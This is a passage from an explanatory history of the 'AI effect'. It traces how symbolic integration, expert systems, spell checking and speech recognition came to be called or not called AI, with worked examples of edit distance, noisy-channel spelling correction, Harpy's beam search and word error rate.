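The program was also not as good as its reputation. Samuel described it in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967) as greatly improved but "still unable to outplay checker masters". He wrote in a draft epilogue, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), that two basic assumptions behind the earlier work now seemed untenable. Computers had not yet mastered checkers in the 1960s, so critics who were unimpressed by computer checkers then were not necessarily showing the AI effect.

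One of Samuel's criteria for choosing checkers was that nobody knew a procedure that would guarantee a win or a draw. Checkers stopped meeting that criterion in 2007, when Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta found a way of playing that never loses. Samuel used his criteria to choose a research problem, but anyone who used them to define intelligence would have to stop crediting checkers programs with it once somebody solved the game.

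### SAINT and symbolic integration

Integrating a formula symbolically means finding another formula whose derivative is the original. Differentiation follows a fixed recipe, but students learn integration as a collection of tricks and have to guess which one will help, so it looked like a good test of intelligence. Slagle (1961) described a program called SAINT (Symbolic Automatic Integrator) in *A heuristic program that solves symbolic integration problems in freshman calculus*, a doctoral thesis that Minsky supervised at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

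SAINT first compared the problem with a table of standard integrals. If nothing matched, it made changes that are always safe, such as splitting a sum into separate integrals. If that was not enough, it tried changes that often help but may lead nowhere, such as substituting a new variable. Each change produced new and, with luck, simpler problems. SAINT kept track of them all and worked next on whichever looked easiest. Take this example:

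∫ (1/*x* + 2*x*e^(*x*²)) d*x*

Splitting the sum gives 1/*x*, which is in the table and integrates to ln|*x*|. The other term, 2*x*e^(*x*²), is not in the table, but substituting *u* = *x*² turns its integral into that of e^*u*, which is in the table. The answer is ln|*x*| + e^(*x*²), plus a constant.

SAINT solved 52 of 54 problems from MIT's first-year calculus examinations, averaging about two minutes each. Slagle compared it to a good freshman. Under Minsky's later definition it was plainly AI, since a freshman needs intelligence to pass calculus.

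Six years later Joel Moses, another of Minsky's students, wrote SIN, a program that solved most of SAINT's problems in under a second. It relied much less on trial and error and much more on identifying the type of integral and applying the right method. By then integration was so familiar that designers of programming languages for algebra used it as an informal test of their languages. At the end of the 1960s the mathematician Robert Risch worked out a systematic procedure for deciding whether functions in a large class have integrals that can be written in terms of familiar functions.

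Symbolic integration now belongs to computer algebra, the field behind programs such as Mathematica and Maple. Garson O'Toole (2024), in *Quote*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, recalls that researchers made such progress with symbolic mathematics that it ceased to be part of AI and became a subfield of algorithm design and analysis. The work lost the name AI for an innocent reason, since theory had replaced much of the guesswork and people who knew the algebra were now best placed to improve the programs. Hardly anybody calls Mathematica AI, though it still meets Minsky's definition because students need intelligence to integrate by hand.

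### Where the sayings come from

Complaints about the public's attitude began very early. Paul Armer, who worked on computing at the RAND Corporation, a California research institute, wrote "Attitudes toward Intelligent Machines", an essay that surveys the arguments against such machines and treats intelligence as a matter of degree. People usually date it to 1963, but a bibliography reproduced by Ptak (2011) lists a RAND version from 30 September 1960. Ptak also quotes an article that compares a computer at a chess tournament to a bicycle in an Olympic footrace. The article predicts that chess players will one day change their rules "to prohibit mechanical aids", and treats this as a sign of progress by researchers. Players could adopt such a rule without taking a position on whether the machine is intelligent.

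Minsky's best-known remark on the subject comes from his January 1961 survey of the field, in which he also criticised Samuel. He took "intelligence" to mean only "the complex of performances which we happen to respect, but do not understand". He was describing his own experience of programs, not complaining about unfair critics. When we look inside a program for the intelligent part, we find only routines that call other routines, and at the bottom "senseless loops and sequences of trivial operations". He compared this to a theorem that seems deep until we really understand its proof, and then seems trivial. He concluded that failing to find the intelligence in a program is no reason to say that computers cannot think, because the same might happen if we ever understood people.

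In *Machines Who Think*, her history of AI first published in 1979, Pamela McCorduck wrote that every time somebody got a computer to do something, such as playing good checkers, "there was a chorus of critics to say, but that's not thinking". O'Toole traces the sentence to the first edition, and Krašovec (2025), in *The AI effect today*, quotes it from page 204 of the 2004 edition, so the attribution is secure. But McCorduck names no critics in the sentence, and it cannot show that any of them had once accepted good checkers as a sign of thinking.

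Krašovec argues that the AI effect was relatively rare while AI was weak, and that people then more often made the mistake of crediting programs with feelings and understanding they did not have. This is called the ELIZA effect, after a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist. In her memoir *This Could Be Important*, McCorduck (2019) recalls watching the Soviet computer scientist Andrei Yershov try a program of this kind at Stanford in 1965. He knew he was typing to a computer, but within a few exchanges he was confiding his worries about his family. Her chorus of critics dates from the same years, however, so both reactions seem to have been common, perhaps because conversation invites sympathy in a way that checkers does not.

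Krašovec defends the intelligence of current AI but calls early AI unintelligent because it only applied preset rules. This description fits SAINT but is less accurate for Samuel's program, which changed its own weights and so did not play entirely by rules Samuel had set.

The most quoted saying is Tesler's theorem, named after the computer scientist Larry Tesler. Douglas Hofstadter printed it in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". In *CV*, a page on his personal website, Tesler writes that he actually said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet", in about 1970. Hofstadter's wording is about the name of a field and is close to Elaine Rich's 1983 definition, while Tesler's is about the denial of intelligence. Tesler attributes this denial to human vanity, because many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence and so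 conclude that whatever a machine or an animal can do must be something else. Hofstadter's own commentary is also about what people count as real thinking, so he seems to have understood Tesler and changed the wording anyway. The 1970 date depends on Tesler's memory, since the earliest printed version is Hofstadter's.

Others made the same point as Tesler. In 1971 the British researcher Donald Michie credited Bertram Raphael with the remark that AI is a collective name for problems we do not yet know how to solve properly by computer. O'Toole found a series of similar lines between 1982 and 1985, several of them anonymous. Some are about success ("If it's useful, it isn't AI") and others are about explanation ("If you can understand how it works, it isn't AI"). The latter are closer to what Turing had said in 1948.

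The line credited to John McCarthy, "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore", is the most poorly sourced of all. O'Toole traced it back only to October 2011, when Bertrand Meyer attributed it to McCarthy, who had just died. Books by Nick Bostrom, Melanie Mitchell and Mustafa Suleyman repeat the attribution, but all three cite the same 2012 article by Moshe Vardi, so they count as one source. McCarthy may have said it. The idea was circulating decades earlier, and it fits his view that working programs deserve some credit for intelligence.

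Two later remarks are easier to trace because journalists published them at the time. Rodney Brooks, then head of MIT's AI laboratory, told *Wired* in March 2002 that whenever researchers figure out a piece of intelligence, it stops seeming magical and people call it just a computation. In 2006 Bostrom told CNN that "once something becomes useful enough and common enough it's not labeled AI anymore". Brooks was describing how people lose respect for a machine once it is explained, whereas Bostrom was talking about how everyday use changes what they call it.

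| Saying, shortened | Earliest known source | Is the attribution secure? | What people withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performances we respect but do not understand | Minsky, 1961 | Yes | Credit for intelligence |
| Problems we cannot yet solve by computer | Michie, 1971, crediting Raphael | Second-hand | The name |
| "That's not thinking" | McCorduck, 1979 | Yes | Credit for intelligence |
| "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet" | Hofstadter, 1979, crediting Tesler | Tesler corrected the wording | The name |
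| "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet" | Tesler's later account of about 1970 | Yes, but the date rests on memory | Credit for intelligence |
| "If it works, it isn't AI" | Anonymous, 1984 | No; credited to Edward Feigenbaum in 1988 | The name |
| "No one calls it AI anymore" | Meyer, 2011, crediting McCarthy | No | The name |
| Just a computation | Brooks in *Wired*, 2002 | Yes, in an interview | Credit for intelligence |
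| "Not labeled AI anymore" | Bostrom on CNN, 2006 | Yes, in an interview | The name |

It is not clear who first used the phrase "AI effect". Tesler credits it only to "others". Krašovec takes it from a 2019 article by Michael Haenlein and Andreas Kaplan, but the science-fiction writer James Hogan had used it in *Mind Matters*, a popular book on AI from the late 1990s, and described it as something AI researchers already talked about. It may well have been laboratory slang before it appeared in print.

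### How solved problems leave the field

In the 2004 edition of her history, McCorduck described an "odd paradox". When an AI program works, people in the field where it is useful adopt it as an ordinary tool, leaving AI researchers with the unsolved problems. Minsky similarly observed that successful ideas from AI tend to grow into separate disciplines.

Handing solved problems over to other fields can hurt AI's reputation. Suppose researchers start with ten problems, solve one every five years and hand each solution over to another field. After twenty-five years they have solved five, but a visitor who asks what AI is working on will hear only about the other five. The visitor may wrongly conclude that AI never works, because they are judging the field by its unsolved problems. This can happen even if nobody misleads the visitor or changes their mind about what intelligence is.

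Expert systems, which are programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, fit this pattern too, though less well than symbolic integration did. The first to succeed commercially was R1, which the Digital Equipment Corporation used to check customers' computer orders and work out which parts each machine needed. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), whose study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy examined past AI forecasts, quotes Russell and Norvig's figures for the boom that followed. By 1986 R1 was saving Digital an estimated $40 million a year. The chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and another 500 in development, and nearly every large American corporation had its own AI group.

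A system like R1 holds a list of facts about the current case and a large set of rules of the form "if these conditions hold, do this". It finds the rules whose conditions match the facts, chooses one and carries it out. That changes the facts, so it looks for matching rules again, and it stops when none is left. Checking every rule against every fact each time would be very slow. In the 1970s Charles Forgy of Carnegie Mellon University devised a method called Rete, which stores partial matches and rechecks only what has changed.

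Banks and insurers now use software that works in much the same way to decide, for example, which loan applications to refer to a human, but vendors sell it as "business rules management". Neuron Data sold a tool for building expert systems in the 1980s. By about 2000 it had become Blaze Software and was selling a product for managing business rules. Drools, a widely used open-source rules engine, was built on a version of Rete.

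The new name describes the product better from the buyer's point of view. The rules in R1 captured the know-how of specialists, whereas many of a bank's rules, such as a minimum age of eighteen for a loan, are simply policy and require no expertise. But vendors also had a commercial reason to change the name. Many expert systems had proved expensive to maintain and unreliable outside a narrow range of cases, and the market for them had collapsed by the end of the 1980s. The technology survived because it worked, but "expert system" had become a poor name for marketing it.

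### Avoiding the name on purpose

Some engineers wanted to keep words like "thinking" away from machines before AI had a name. In 1953 John Meszar of Bell Laboratories wrote about the automatic switches that were replacing telephone operators. He urged "divorcing certain mental operations from the concept of thinking", as History of Information's *John Meszar Asks To What Extent Can Human Mental Processes be Duplicated* recounts. He hoped that people would more readily accept that automatic systems could do such work if nobody described it as thought.

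IBM seems to have reasoned in a similar way. McCorduck's memoir mentions the company's once "fraught relationship" with AI. Historians say that around 1960 IBM began to worry about frightening its customers, cut back its AI research and had its salesmen tell them that computers only did as they were told. Samuel, who worked for IBM, made the same argument, though this does not prove that he held the view for the company's sake. In these cases people avoided the language of intelligence because it was alarming, at a time when the machines had not yet succeeded at very much and AI had not yet disappointed anyone.

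The disappointment came later, during the AI winters, when funding fell and the field's reputation was poor. In 1966 an official committee reported that machine translation of general scientific text was nowhere in sight, and the American government cancelled its funding for the work. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical report for the British government, which then ended support for AI research at all but two universities. Three years later the AI researcher Drew McDermott wrote that his field had always been "on the border of respectability". Another winter followed the collapse of the expert-systems market in the late 1980s.

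Researchers who needed money had an obvious reason to avoid calling their work AI. When Britain began to fund AI generously again in 1983, through the Alvey Programme, it did so under the heading "intelligent knowledge-based systems". By the early 2000s people doing what an earlier generation would have called AI were applying for grants and jobs in machine learning, informatics, cognitive systems or computational intelligence. The names alone do not establish a motive, because many of these people used different methods and considered themselves part of a different field. But John Markoff wrote in the *New York Times* in October 2005 that at AI's low point some computer scientists and software engineers had avoided the term "for fear of being viewed as wild-eyed dreamers". The next year the *Pittsburgh Business Times* reported that some people thought even the word "robotics" hurt a company's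 chances of raising money.

These reports support a rival explanation, that people dropped the name because AI had disappointed them, not because it had succeeded. In 2008, the entry on the AI effect in an online glossary by the AI software company Stottler Henke suggested that marketing departments avoided the term, perhaps because companies had oversold AI in the first days of expert systems. The title of a 1999 MIT thesis by Phillips, "If It Works, It's Not AI", sounds like a complaint about successes that lose the name, but the thesis is about the AI startups of the 1980s, most of which failed. The slogan may mean that AI gets no credit for what works, or it may be a joke about AI never working.

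AI researchers had certainly oversold their field. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1967 Minsky wrote that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence "within a generation". Muehlhauser places the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973, but also finds that later writers exaggerate it. The most notorious prediction, that a machine would have average human intelligence in three to eight years, comes from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine that attributed it to Minsky, who denied making it. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, only about 27% expected human-level machines within twenty years, and 42% thought they would take more than fifty.

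Overselling can also explain some of the denial that programs were intelligent. Feigenbaum and McCorduck, whom Muehlhauser quotes, recall that the young researchers of the 1950s and 1960s believed that understanding great chess would mean understanding the core of human intellectual behaviour. Someone who accepted this and then saw programs become good at board games but remain useless at everything else could fairly conclude that the theory was wrong and stop treating board games as a test of intelligence.

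The timing helps to separate the two explanations. If people avoided the name only because AI had disappointed them, they should have done so mainly during the winters, and for unsolved problems as much as for solved ones. If success were the only cause, each technology should have lost the name when it began to work well, whatever AI's reputation at the time. Symbolic integration fits the second pattern, because the decisive progress came in the late 1960s, when optimism about AI was near its height. The sayings that O'Toole collected from 1982 to 1985 also come from a boom, when companies were eager to sell things as AI. But success cannot explain why researchers in 2005 avoided the name for work that was far from finished. Disappointment is a much better explanation for that. With business rules, the two explanations are hard to separate, because the programs worked but the industry that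 sold them had disappointed its customers.

Funding could also bring the name back. In *The Relentlessness and Multiple Lives of AI*, Artzi, who works on language technology, endorses the historian Stephanie Dick's point that the name "AI" came to machine-learning researchers from outside, through funding initiatives and publicity, and that they did not adopt it willingly.

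## Spell checking and speech recognition, from research problem to everyday tool, 1961 to 2026

Speech recognition partly fits the AI effect, in which people stop calling a technology AI once it works. Spell checking mostly does not, though popular accounts often use both as examples. Hardly anybody called spell checking AI until it had been in ordinary use for decades.

### A word list for reading handwriting

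Les Earnest, an engineer at MIT, wrote a spell checker because he was trying to make a computer read cursive handwriting. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Lester D. “Les” Earnest* (2013), he calls the checker "a sort of side effect". Handwritten letters run into one another, so a program reading them often produces a string of letters that is not a word. Earnest used a list of common English words to rule out such strings. The book he took the words from gave a lot of weight to the King James Bible, so the list included "thee" and "thou" but lacked "television" and "radar", which he added. On his website, Earnest dates the handwriting reader to 1960 and the checker to 1961.

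Earnest regarded it as the first spell checker, but C. R. Blair had published *A Program for Correcting Spelling Errors* in 1960. Blair's program shortened every word to four letters by dropping the letters least useful for recognising it. "Absorbent" and the misspelling "absorbant" both became ABBT, so the program could replace the misspelling with the correct word. It corrected 89 of 117 misspellings from a secretaries' handbook, got two wrong and could not identify the rest. Blair advised readers to try the list themselves before condemning the machine, and expected most of them to find the experience "humbling". He was comparing the program with human performance, but he described the work as "pattern recognition" and never mentioned AI.

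In the mid-1960s Earnest helped John McCarthy start Stanford's AI laboratory and took his word list with him. He was a poor speller, so he had a student write a program that listed every unrecognised word in a file, with its page and line. The program did not suggest corrections and was, he recalls, "only mildly popular". In 1971 another student, Ralph Gorin, wrote SPELL, which stopped at each doubtful word and suggested alternatives. The laboratory gave it away over the ARPANET, the research network that preceded the internet, and people around the world began using it. XEmacs' *Where it came from*, part of the manual for SPELL's descendant ISPELL, traces the program from Stanford to a Unix version in 1983. By then spell checkers were becoming common in text editors on personal computers.

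### Finding the nearest word

A checker that only looks words up can find a misspelling but cannot correct it. In *A technique for computer detection and correction of spelling errors* (1964), Fred Damerau assumed that a misspelt word contained a single error: a wrong letter, a missing letter, an extra letter or two neighbouring letters in the wrong order. In a test on garbled text, his method correctly identified over 95% of the words with such errors. Gorin's manual for the program *SPELL* (1974) lists the same four kinds of error.

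*Edit distance* makes the idea of a nearby word exact. In its basic form, it is the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string of letters into another. Let D(*i*, *j*) be the distance between the first *i* letters of what somebody typed and the first *j* letters of a dictionary word. D(*i*, *j*) is then the smallest of three numbers:

- D(*i* − 1, *j*) + 1, which deletes a typed letter
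- D(*i*, *j* − 1) + 1, which inserts a letter
- D(*i* − 1, *j* − 1), plus 1 if the two current letters differ, which keeps or replaces a letter

Suppose someone types "recieve" for "receive". Both begin with "rec", so D(3, 3) = 0. The fourth letters, "i" and "e", differ, so D(4, 4) = 1. The fifth letters, "e" and "i", also differ, so D(5, 5) = 2. Deleting the "i" and inserting another after the "e" also takes two steps. The final "ve" matches and adds nothing, so the distance is 2.

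This is a problem because "relieve" is only one substitution away from "recieve", so basic edit distance ranks it above "receive". In *Spelling Correction and the Noisy Channel*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe a version that also counts swapping two neighbouring letters as one step. This adds a fourth option, D(*i* − 2, *j* − 2) + 1, whenever the last two letters compared in one string are the same as those in the other, but in reverse order. Now D(5, 5) = D(3, 3) + 1 = 1, and "receive" ties with "relieve".

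SPELL kept its dictionary in 6,760 short lists, grouped by the words' first two letters and length. It searched only the lists that could contain a word one error away from the misspelling, because calculating a distance to every word would have taken too long. To check for swapped letters in "recieve", it tried the six possible swaps of adjacent letters, the fourth of which gives "receive", and looked up each result. If the program found only one candidate, it typed "I guess" and the word. If it found several, as it would for "recieve" if "relieve" was also in its dictionary, it let the user go through them one by one.

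### Ranking the candidates

In 1990 the standard Unix spell checker still offered no corrections. Its author, Doug McIlroy, thought that a corrector would be more distracting than helpful if it buried people under implausible suggestions. Kernighan, Church and Gale (1990), in *A Spelling Correction Program Based on a Noisy Channel Model*, tried to meet that objection by ranking them. They worked at AT&T Bell Laboratories and borrowed their method from speech recognition. They imagined that a typist has a correct word *c* in mind, and that noise on the way to the keyboard turns it into a typo *t*. The program looks for the *c* that makes this product largest:

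Pr(*c*) × Pr(*t* | *c*)

The first factor, called the prior, is how common the word is. The second, called the channel, is the probability that someone who means *c* will type *t*. By Bayes' rule, the word with the largest product of these two factors is the most probable correction given the typo.

In *Probability scoring for spelling correction*, Church and Gale (1991) estimated both factors from Associated Press news reports, which supplied about a million words and 500 typos a week. Nobody had marked the typos with their corrections, so the program started by treating all slips as equally likely. It corrected the typos on that assumption, counted the slips it had apparently found, and repeated the process with the new counts. In the final counts, people had typed "ie" for "ei" 60 times and never "c" for "l", a difference more than large enough to break the tie between "receive" and "relieve".

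Kernighan and colleagues worked through a harder typo, "acress":

| Candidate | Times in 44 million words | Pr(*t* given *c*) | Probability of being the intended word |
|---|---|---|---|
| acres | 2,879 | 417 in 13 million, or 205 in 6 million | 45% |
| actress | 1,343 | 55 in 470,000 | 37% |
| across | 8,436 | 93 in 10 million | 18% |
| access | 2,280 | 0.98 in 4.7 million | about 0% |
| caress | 4 | 0.95 in 580,000 | about 0% |
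| cress | 0 | 46 in 32 million | about 0% |

"Acres" has two channel figures because the extra "s" could have come before or after the real one. "Across" is by far the most common word, but people rarely type "e" for "o". They drop the "t" after a "c" much more often, so "actress" ranks second.

The full phrase was "stellar and versatile acress whose combination of sass and glamour", so the writer had meant "actress". The program could not use the surrounding words because it looked at one word at a time. Jurafsky and Martin repeat the exercise with newer word counts, which put "across" first. They then take into account the probabilities of the neighbouring words. Between "versatile" and "whose", "actress" is about 210 times as probable as "across", which is enough to move it to first place.

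The Bell Laboratories team also compared the program with people. They took typos with two possible corrections and kept the 329 for which at least two of three judges chose the same one. The program agreed with the majority 87% of the time, compared with 80% without the prior and 75% without the channel. The judges, tested against one another, scored between 96% and 99%. But they could see a line or two of the surrounding text, and were very reluctant to choose without it, so the gap reflects the value of context as well as human skill at spelling.

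Context matters even more when a misspelling is itself another word, as in "fifteen minuets". Jurafsky and Martin cite estimates that 25% to 40% of spelling errors are of this kind. A dictionary check misses them all, but neural correctors can handle them by using the whole sentence. One type works like a translation system, turning a faulty sentence into a correct one piece by piece. Another labels each word with an instruction, such as keep, delete or replace. Developers can easily make training material by adding errors to correct sentences. Such a system learns that "minutes" is much more likely than "minuets" after "fifteen". It can also correct grammar in the same pass, so the distinction between spell checkers and grammar checkers has largely disappeared.

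### Was spell checking ever called AI?

The best evidence for the usual story is that SPELL came from an AI laboratory. IT History Society's *Lester (Les) Donald Earnest* records that Earnest chaired the special interest group on AI of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main society for computer scientists in America. He was therefore as well placed as anyone to present spell checking as AI.

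He doesn't seem to have done so. He later said he had not considered the laboratory's first text checker a significant development, and he had built the original to help read handwriting. In Gorin's manual, the words "artificial intelligence" appear only in the name of the laboratory. The manual describes word lists, file formats and commands. Meaning comes up only once, in a suggestion that "semantic information" in the dictionary might some day help to choose a correction.

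Later researchers classified spelling correction under fields other than AI. Durham, Lamb and Saxe (1982) added a simple corrector to a heavily used interactive program and found that it corrected more than a quarter of users' errors. Their paper's keywords include "user interfaces" and "interactive programs" but not AI. Kernighan and colleagues presented their work at a conference on computational linguistics. ACM's (1998) classification of computing research placed text editing under document processing, in a different branch from AI.

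There is some evidence against this. Church and Gale wrote that finding the right way to estimate their probabilities was a challenge "for both statistics and artificial intelligence". But they also called their simplest methods of using context "much too simple" compared with the sophisticated methods used in AI, so they saw AI as more ambitious than their own work.

Church and Rau (1995), in *Commercial Applications of Natural Language Processing*, come closest to the usual story. Their article appeared under the banner "advances in traditional AI", and they put spell checkers in the middle of a scale from well-understood to forward-looking techniques. They repeat the saying that a problem is no longer AI once a machine can solve it, and suggest that something similar happens in natural language processing (NLP): "If we know how to do it, then maybe it isn't NLP." They think grammar checking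 clearly belongs to NLP, "perhaps solely because it has yet to be 'solved'".

This is a good description of the AI effect by people who knew the technology well, but they were asking whether spelling correction counted as language processing, not whether it counted as AI. They did not say that anyone had once called it AI and then stopped. A few researchers saw some connection with AI, but spell checking was never widely called AI in the decades when it became an ordinary tool, so it had no such label to lose. Minsky's definition would have included it, which may be why people looking back assume that it used to count as AI.

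### Speech understanding and Harpy, 1971 to 1976

Speech recognition has a much better claim. In the oral history, Earnest remembers Raj Reddy's early work on speech as one of the notable projects at the Stanford AI laboratory. Reddy later moved to Carnegie Mellon University, a main participant in the five-year speech-understanding programme that ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, began in 1971.

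In 1969 John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, who had led the 1966 committee on machine translation, published a letter called "Whither Speech Recognition?" in which he compared people in the field to "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". He thought performance would remain very limited unless machines understood what people were saying roughly as well as a native speaker does. On that view, a machine would have to be intelligent to take dictation.

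ARPA's goal was a system with a 1,000-word vocabulary that could handle connected speech from several cooperative speakers in a quiet room, with an error rate below 10%. An error meant misunderstanding a sentence, so a system could get a small word wrong and still succeed if it carried out the right request.

Harpy, which Bruce Lowerre wrote at Carnegie Mellon under Reddy, met the goal in 1976. It knew 1,011 words and answered requests for documents, such as papers on a given subject. Lowerre had first compiled everything it knew about grammar, pronunciation and the way words run together into one network of about 15,000 states. Each state stood for a speech sound, and every path from beginning to end spelled out a sentence that Harpy could accept. It recognised an utterance as follows:

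1. It divided the sound into short segments and compared each with 98 stored patterns of speech sounds.
2. Starting from the beginning of the network, it extended each possible path by one segment and added to the path's score according to how well the sound matched.
3. It dropped every path whose score fell too far behind the best one, and extended the rest by another segment.
4. When the speech ended, it took the best complete path and traced it backwards to read off the words.

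In the third step, called beam search, Harpy followed several promising paths at once. A complete search would have followed an enormous number of paths, and a search that kept only the best match so far would have failed whenever a wrong sentence matched the first sounds better than the correct one. If the first sound in "give me" matched "k" slightly better than "g", Harpy would keep both possibilities for a while and could use later sounds to pick the right one.

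In tests Harpy understood about 95% of sentences. Dennis Klatt's 1977 review of the programme reported 44% and 24% for two systems from other organisations, although they faced harder tasks with many more possible words at each point. The comparison shows how much Harpy gained from its narrow grammar. Harpy could not recognise an ordinary sentence that had no path through its network, and nobody could have written down a network for everything people say. ARPA did not fund the five-year continuation that researchers had hoped for. This was a reasonable response to a system that worked only for a small artificial language, although one could also see it as a failure to credit success.

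### From hidden Markov models to end-to-end systems

Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM and James Baker, whose earlier program Dragon had influenced Harpy, were already working on the approach that replaced hand-built networks. They used the noisy-channel formula years before Kernighan and colleagues borrowed it for spelling. Given the sound *A*, the system searches for the sequence of words *W* that makes Pr(*W*) × Pr(*A* | *W*) largest.

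A *hidden Markov model* supplies the second factor. It treats speech as a chain of states, each roughly a part of a speech sound. At each moment the speaker stays in the same state or moves on, with certain probabilities, and each state produces some sounds more often than others. The states are "hidden" because a listener hears only the sounds. Because the speaker can stay in a state for longer, the same model can fit a word spoken slowly or quickly. The system learns the probabilities from recordings with transcripts. A separate language model, which in its simplest form counts how often words follow one another, supplies Pr(*W*).

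None of this requires the machine to know what anybody means, which Pierce had thought necessary. The language model does supply some of what a native speaker knows, because it makes "write a letter" far more likely than "right a letter", although they sound the same. Pierce was right that sound alone would not be enough, but he overestimated how much understanding the task required. By the 1990s, anyone who had shared his view in 1969 had a good reason to stop treating dictation as proof of intelligence. This is denial of intelligence, based here on a discovery about the task.

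Deep neural networks began to replace parts of these systems around 2010. At first they only estimated how well each slice of sound fitted each state, and the rest of the hidden Markov model stayed the same. In 2011 Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu at Microsoft reported that this change alone cut the error rate on one set of telephone conversations from 27.4% to 18.5%. *End-to-end* systems then replaced the separate parts with a single network that turns sound into text, learning pronunciation and word order together. OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, was trained this way on 680,000 hours of recordings with transcripts collected from the internet.

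### Word error rate

Researchers usually score transcripts by *word error rate*:

(substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

This is edit distance again, with words in place of letters and no allowance for swaps. Here is an example:

- Spoken: please send the report to her office by noon
- Transcript: please send a report to office by the noon

The transcript has "a" for "the" (a substitution), leaves out "her" (a deletion) and adds "the" before "noon" (an insertion). Nine words were spoken, so the error rate is 3/9, or about 33%. A recipient would still know more or less what to do. If the system transcribed "noon" as "nine", that would count as only one error, but the report might arrive at the wrong time. The rate can exceed 100% if a system inserts enough words.

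### The claims of human parity

In October 2016 Wayne Xiong and colleagues at Microsoft published "Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition". They used two sets of recorded telephone calls from an official American evaluation held in 2000. In the Switchboard calls, strangers discuss an assigned topic. The CallHome calls are harder to follow because friends and relatives talk about whatever they like.

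To measure human performance, Microsoft sent the recordings through the process it already used for commercial transcription. One professional typed out the speech, and another listened again and corrected the transcript. The transcribers heard each side of a call separately, in the same short pieces the machine was given. They didn't have to untangle two voices, but they also couldn't hear what the speaker was replying to.

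IBM disputed the result in March 2017. George Saon and colleagues had their own professionals transcribe the same calls, with three working independently and a fourth checking their work. IBM used the best of the three as its measure of human performance.

| Team | Machine, Switchboard | People, Switchboard | Machine, CallHome | People, CallHome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2016 (revised paper) | 5.8% | 5.9% | 11.0% | 11.3% |
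| IBM, March 2017 | 5.5% | 5.1% | 10.3% | 6.8% |

IBM's machine made fewer errors than Microsoft's, but IBM concluded that machines had not yet reached human level, because its human transcribers had also made fewer errors than Microsoft's. In August 2017 Microsoft reported a 5.1% error rate on Switchboard, equal to IBM's human figure. On CallHome, IBM's best transcriber remained far ahead of both companies' machine results in those two papers.

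The dispute affects any definition of AI that refers to human performance. Under Elaine Rich's 1983 definition, which limits AI to things people still do better, transcribing Switchboard calls stopped being AI in October 2016 if Microsoft's transcribers are the standard, but was still AI the following spring if IBM's are. Richard Lippmann's 1997 estimate put human error on such calls at about 4%, a standard that even the August result did not meet. Both companies' choices were reasonable, since Microsoft measured what a customer would get from an ordinary professional service and IBM measured what a careful person can do.

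IBM also pointed out that 36 of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard test appeared in the material used to train the systems. The systems had therefore trained on most of the voices, which may help explain why they did so much worse on CallHome. A claim of parity on Switchboard was fair for those recordings, but it was little evidence of how well a system would transcribe a phone call from someone whose voice was not in its training data.

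Andreas Stolcke and Jasha Droppo of Microsoft later compared the mistakes people and machines made in transcripts. Both tended to get the same short words wrong, but the machine was more likely to confuse "uh-huh", used to encourage the other person to go on, with "uh", used when hesitating. In an informal version of the imitation game, they showed people pairs of transcripts and asked which one came from the machine. The guesses were right about 53% of the time, hardly better than chance.

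### Accents, noise and invented sentences

Error rates have continued to fall, but they depend heavily on who is speaking and where. In 2025 Nvidia released Canary-Qwen, a model whose error rate averaged 5.6% across a public collection of English tests. The rate was 1.6% on clearly read audiobooks and about 10% on recordings of meetings. When Nvidia mixed noise into the audiobooks, the rate rose to about 10% with noise as loud as the speech and about 31% with noise moderately louder.

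Accents have been a persistent weakness of speech recognition. In 2020, Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested commercial systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft and found average error rates of 35% for Black Americans and 19% for white Americans. The gap remained when both groups said the same phrases, so the systems were worse at recognizing the sounds themselves. In 2023, researchers at the University of Edinburgh tested several systems on conversations between people with accents from around the world. Whisper did best, with an error rate of 19.7%, compared with 2.7% on clearly read American English. Newer models have improved on some of these figures, but an average over standard tests can still hide large differences between speakers.

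End-to-end systems can also make mistakes that Harpy could not. A network that has learned to produce fluent text may go on producing it when nobody is speaking. In 2024 Koenecke and other colleagues found that about 1% of the Whisper transcripts in their sample contained whole phrases or sentences that no one had said. Such errors add little to an average word error rate, but they could do real harm in a medical record or a court transcript.

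### When speech recognition was called AI

Unlike spell checking, speech recognition was a recognised part of AI research. ACM (1991) listed "Speech recognition and synthesis" under artificial intelligence in its classification, in the same group as machine translation. Reddy shared the 1994 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for building large AI systems. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig covered speech recognition in the first edition of their AI textbook in 1995, and in 2009 they still gave an airline's telephone booking system as an example of what AI could do.

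The name "artificial intelligence" became less common elsewhere. Many people who worked on hidden Markov models were engineers or statisticians, and they presented their results at conferences on acoustics, signal processing and speech. Baker and his wife Janet founded Dragon Systems in 1982. In 1997 the company released Dragon NaturallySpeaking, which let people dictate to a home computer without pausing between words. It sold the program as speech recognition, a more useful description for buyers, who wanted to know what the software did.

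So people did stop calling speech recognition AI to some extent, more on product packaging than in textbooks. But success is only one of the reasons. The change began when a different group of researchers took over the problem with different methods, well before the programs worked well enough for most people to use. Symbolic integration left AI in a similar way, but it was largely solved by then, while speech recognition was still far from solved.

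The claims of parity fit the usual story even less well. Xiong and colleagues worked in a division that Microsoft had just named Artificial Intelligence and Research. Microsoft was calling the achievement AI while announcing that a machine could recognize speech as well as people.

### The name returns

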